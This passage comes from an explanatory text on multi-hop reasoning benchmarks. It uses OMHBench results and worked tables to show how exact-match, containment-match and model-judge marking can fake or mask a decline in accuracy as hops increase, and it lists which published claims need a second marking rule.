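Strict and free-form marking agree when there is only one way to write the answer. In *OMHBench* (Kim, Bang and colleagues, 2025), every answer is a positive whole number. Its three-hop questions split the facts between a text, an image and a speech recording. A simpler two-hop example asks for the inventory of the company whose goodwill is 8314. The goodwill figures appear only in a chart and the inventories only in the text, so the model has to find the company in the chart and then look up its inventory in the text.

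To test their marking, Kim and colleagues took 600 of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, half from each part of the benchmark, and had them marked by exact match, by people and by four model judges. All the methods gave the same scores, 72.7% on one part and 45.7% on the other. The test covers only one model, and the exact-match program has to extract the final number before marking it. A model that put its answers inside longer prose, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on Omanic, could still lose marks during extraction.

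Large differences on this benchmark are easier to trust because marking has been largely ruled out as their cause. Kim and colleagues asked each question in six versions that had the same answer but differed in which medium held the facts for each hop. In the simpler part of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash got 98% right when the order was speech recording, image, text, and 60% when it was image, text, speech recording.

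Whole numbers are no protection against containment match, however, because a long calculation can contain the right number by accident.

### How marking can create or hide a decline

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly regardless of the number of hops. Its answers get wordier with more hops, so exact match wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers at two hops, 8% at three and 15% at four.

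| Hops | True accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Exact match score | Baseline with 94% per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 2% | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 90% | 8% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 90% | 15% | 77% | 78% |

The last column gives the scores expected if the model got each hop right 94% of the time and its errors were independent. The exact match scores fit this baseline almost perfectly, so a researcher who saw only those scores could conclude that errors compound, although the model is equally accurate at every length.

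Containment match can make accuracy appear to fall less than it does as hops are added. Suppose true accuracy falls from 90% at two hops to 70% at four. If the model writes more on four-hop questions and mentions more candidates along the way, more of its wrong answers will happen to contain the reference and be marked correct, so the measured drop will be smaller than 20 points.

| Hops | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Containment match score |
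|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 3 | 80% | 30% | 86% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 85% |

A 20-point decline now looks like a 6-point decline, mostly between two and three hops, so a researcher might conclude that errors stop compounding at three hops.

Researchers could catch either problem by marking a few answers by hand at each length. In the first example, about 15% of the answers that exact match rejects at two hops are actually correct, compared with 57% at four. Checking 50 rejected answers at each length would therefore find about 8 correct ones at two hops and 29 at four. In the second example, researchers would need to check the accepted answers, of which about 1% are wrong at two hops and 18% at four.

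### Which claims need a second marking rule?

A claim about the effect of hops or length should be checked with a second marking rule if answers may differ in form or length between the conditions compared. The likely direction of the marking error also matters, because a rule that favours long answers can't easily create a decline with length. A decline under such a rule is therefore more believable than a flat curve.

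| Claim | Marking | How marking could mislead | Is a second rule needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought adds little on HotpotQA (Ariel and colleagues) | Exact match | Models may word answers differently after reasoning | Yes |
| ComposeRAG's accuracy falls as its outputs get longer (Wu and colleagues) | Containment match | Long outputs pass too easily | Only for the size of the fall |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo does no worse at four hops than at two (Baker and colleagues) | Containment match | Could hide a decline | Yes |
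| Accuracy falls from two hops to five in the data room (Sánchez) | Containment match | Rejects some correct wordings | Mainly for the size of the fall |
| Later facts in a long answer are less accurate (Obaid ul Islam and colleagues) | Model judge | The judge may miss facts late in the text | Yes |
| Chains of maths problems score below the baseline (*R-HORIZON*) | Every answer must be right | Little room for different wordings | No |

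Agent benchmarks need the same check. In most failures on APIFlow-Bench's longest chains, the agent left the system in the correct state but its final answer was marked wrong. Researchers would need to know how many of those answers a person would have accepted before counting them as reasoning errors.

Comparisons with the independence baseline also need a second marking rule because, as with MoreHopQA, strict marking of the sub-questions can make the baseline too low. Suppose a model gets each of four hops right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It should then answer 66% of the full questions correctly. If exact match wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers to both sub-questions and full questions, the measured accuracy per hop is 85.5% and the baseline falls to 53%, but the score on the full questions only falls to 62%. The model then appears to beat the baseline by 9 points,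 although it has repaired no errors and taken no shortcuts.
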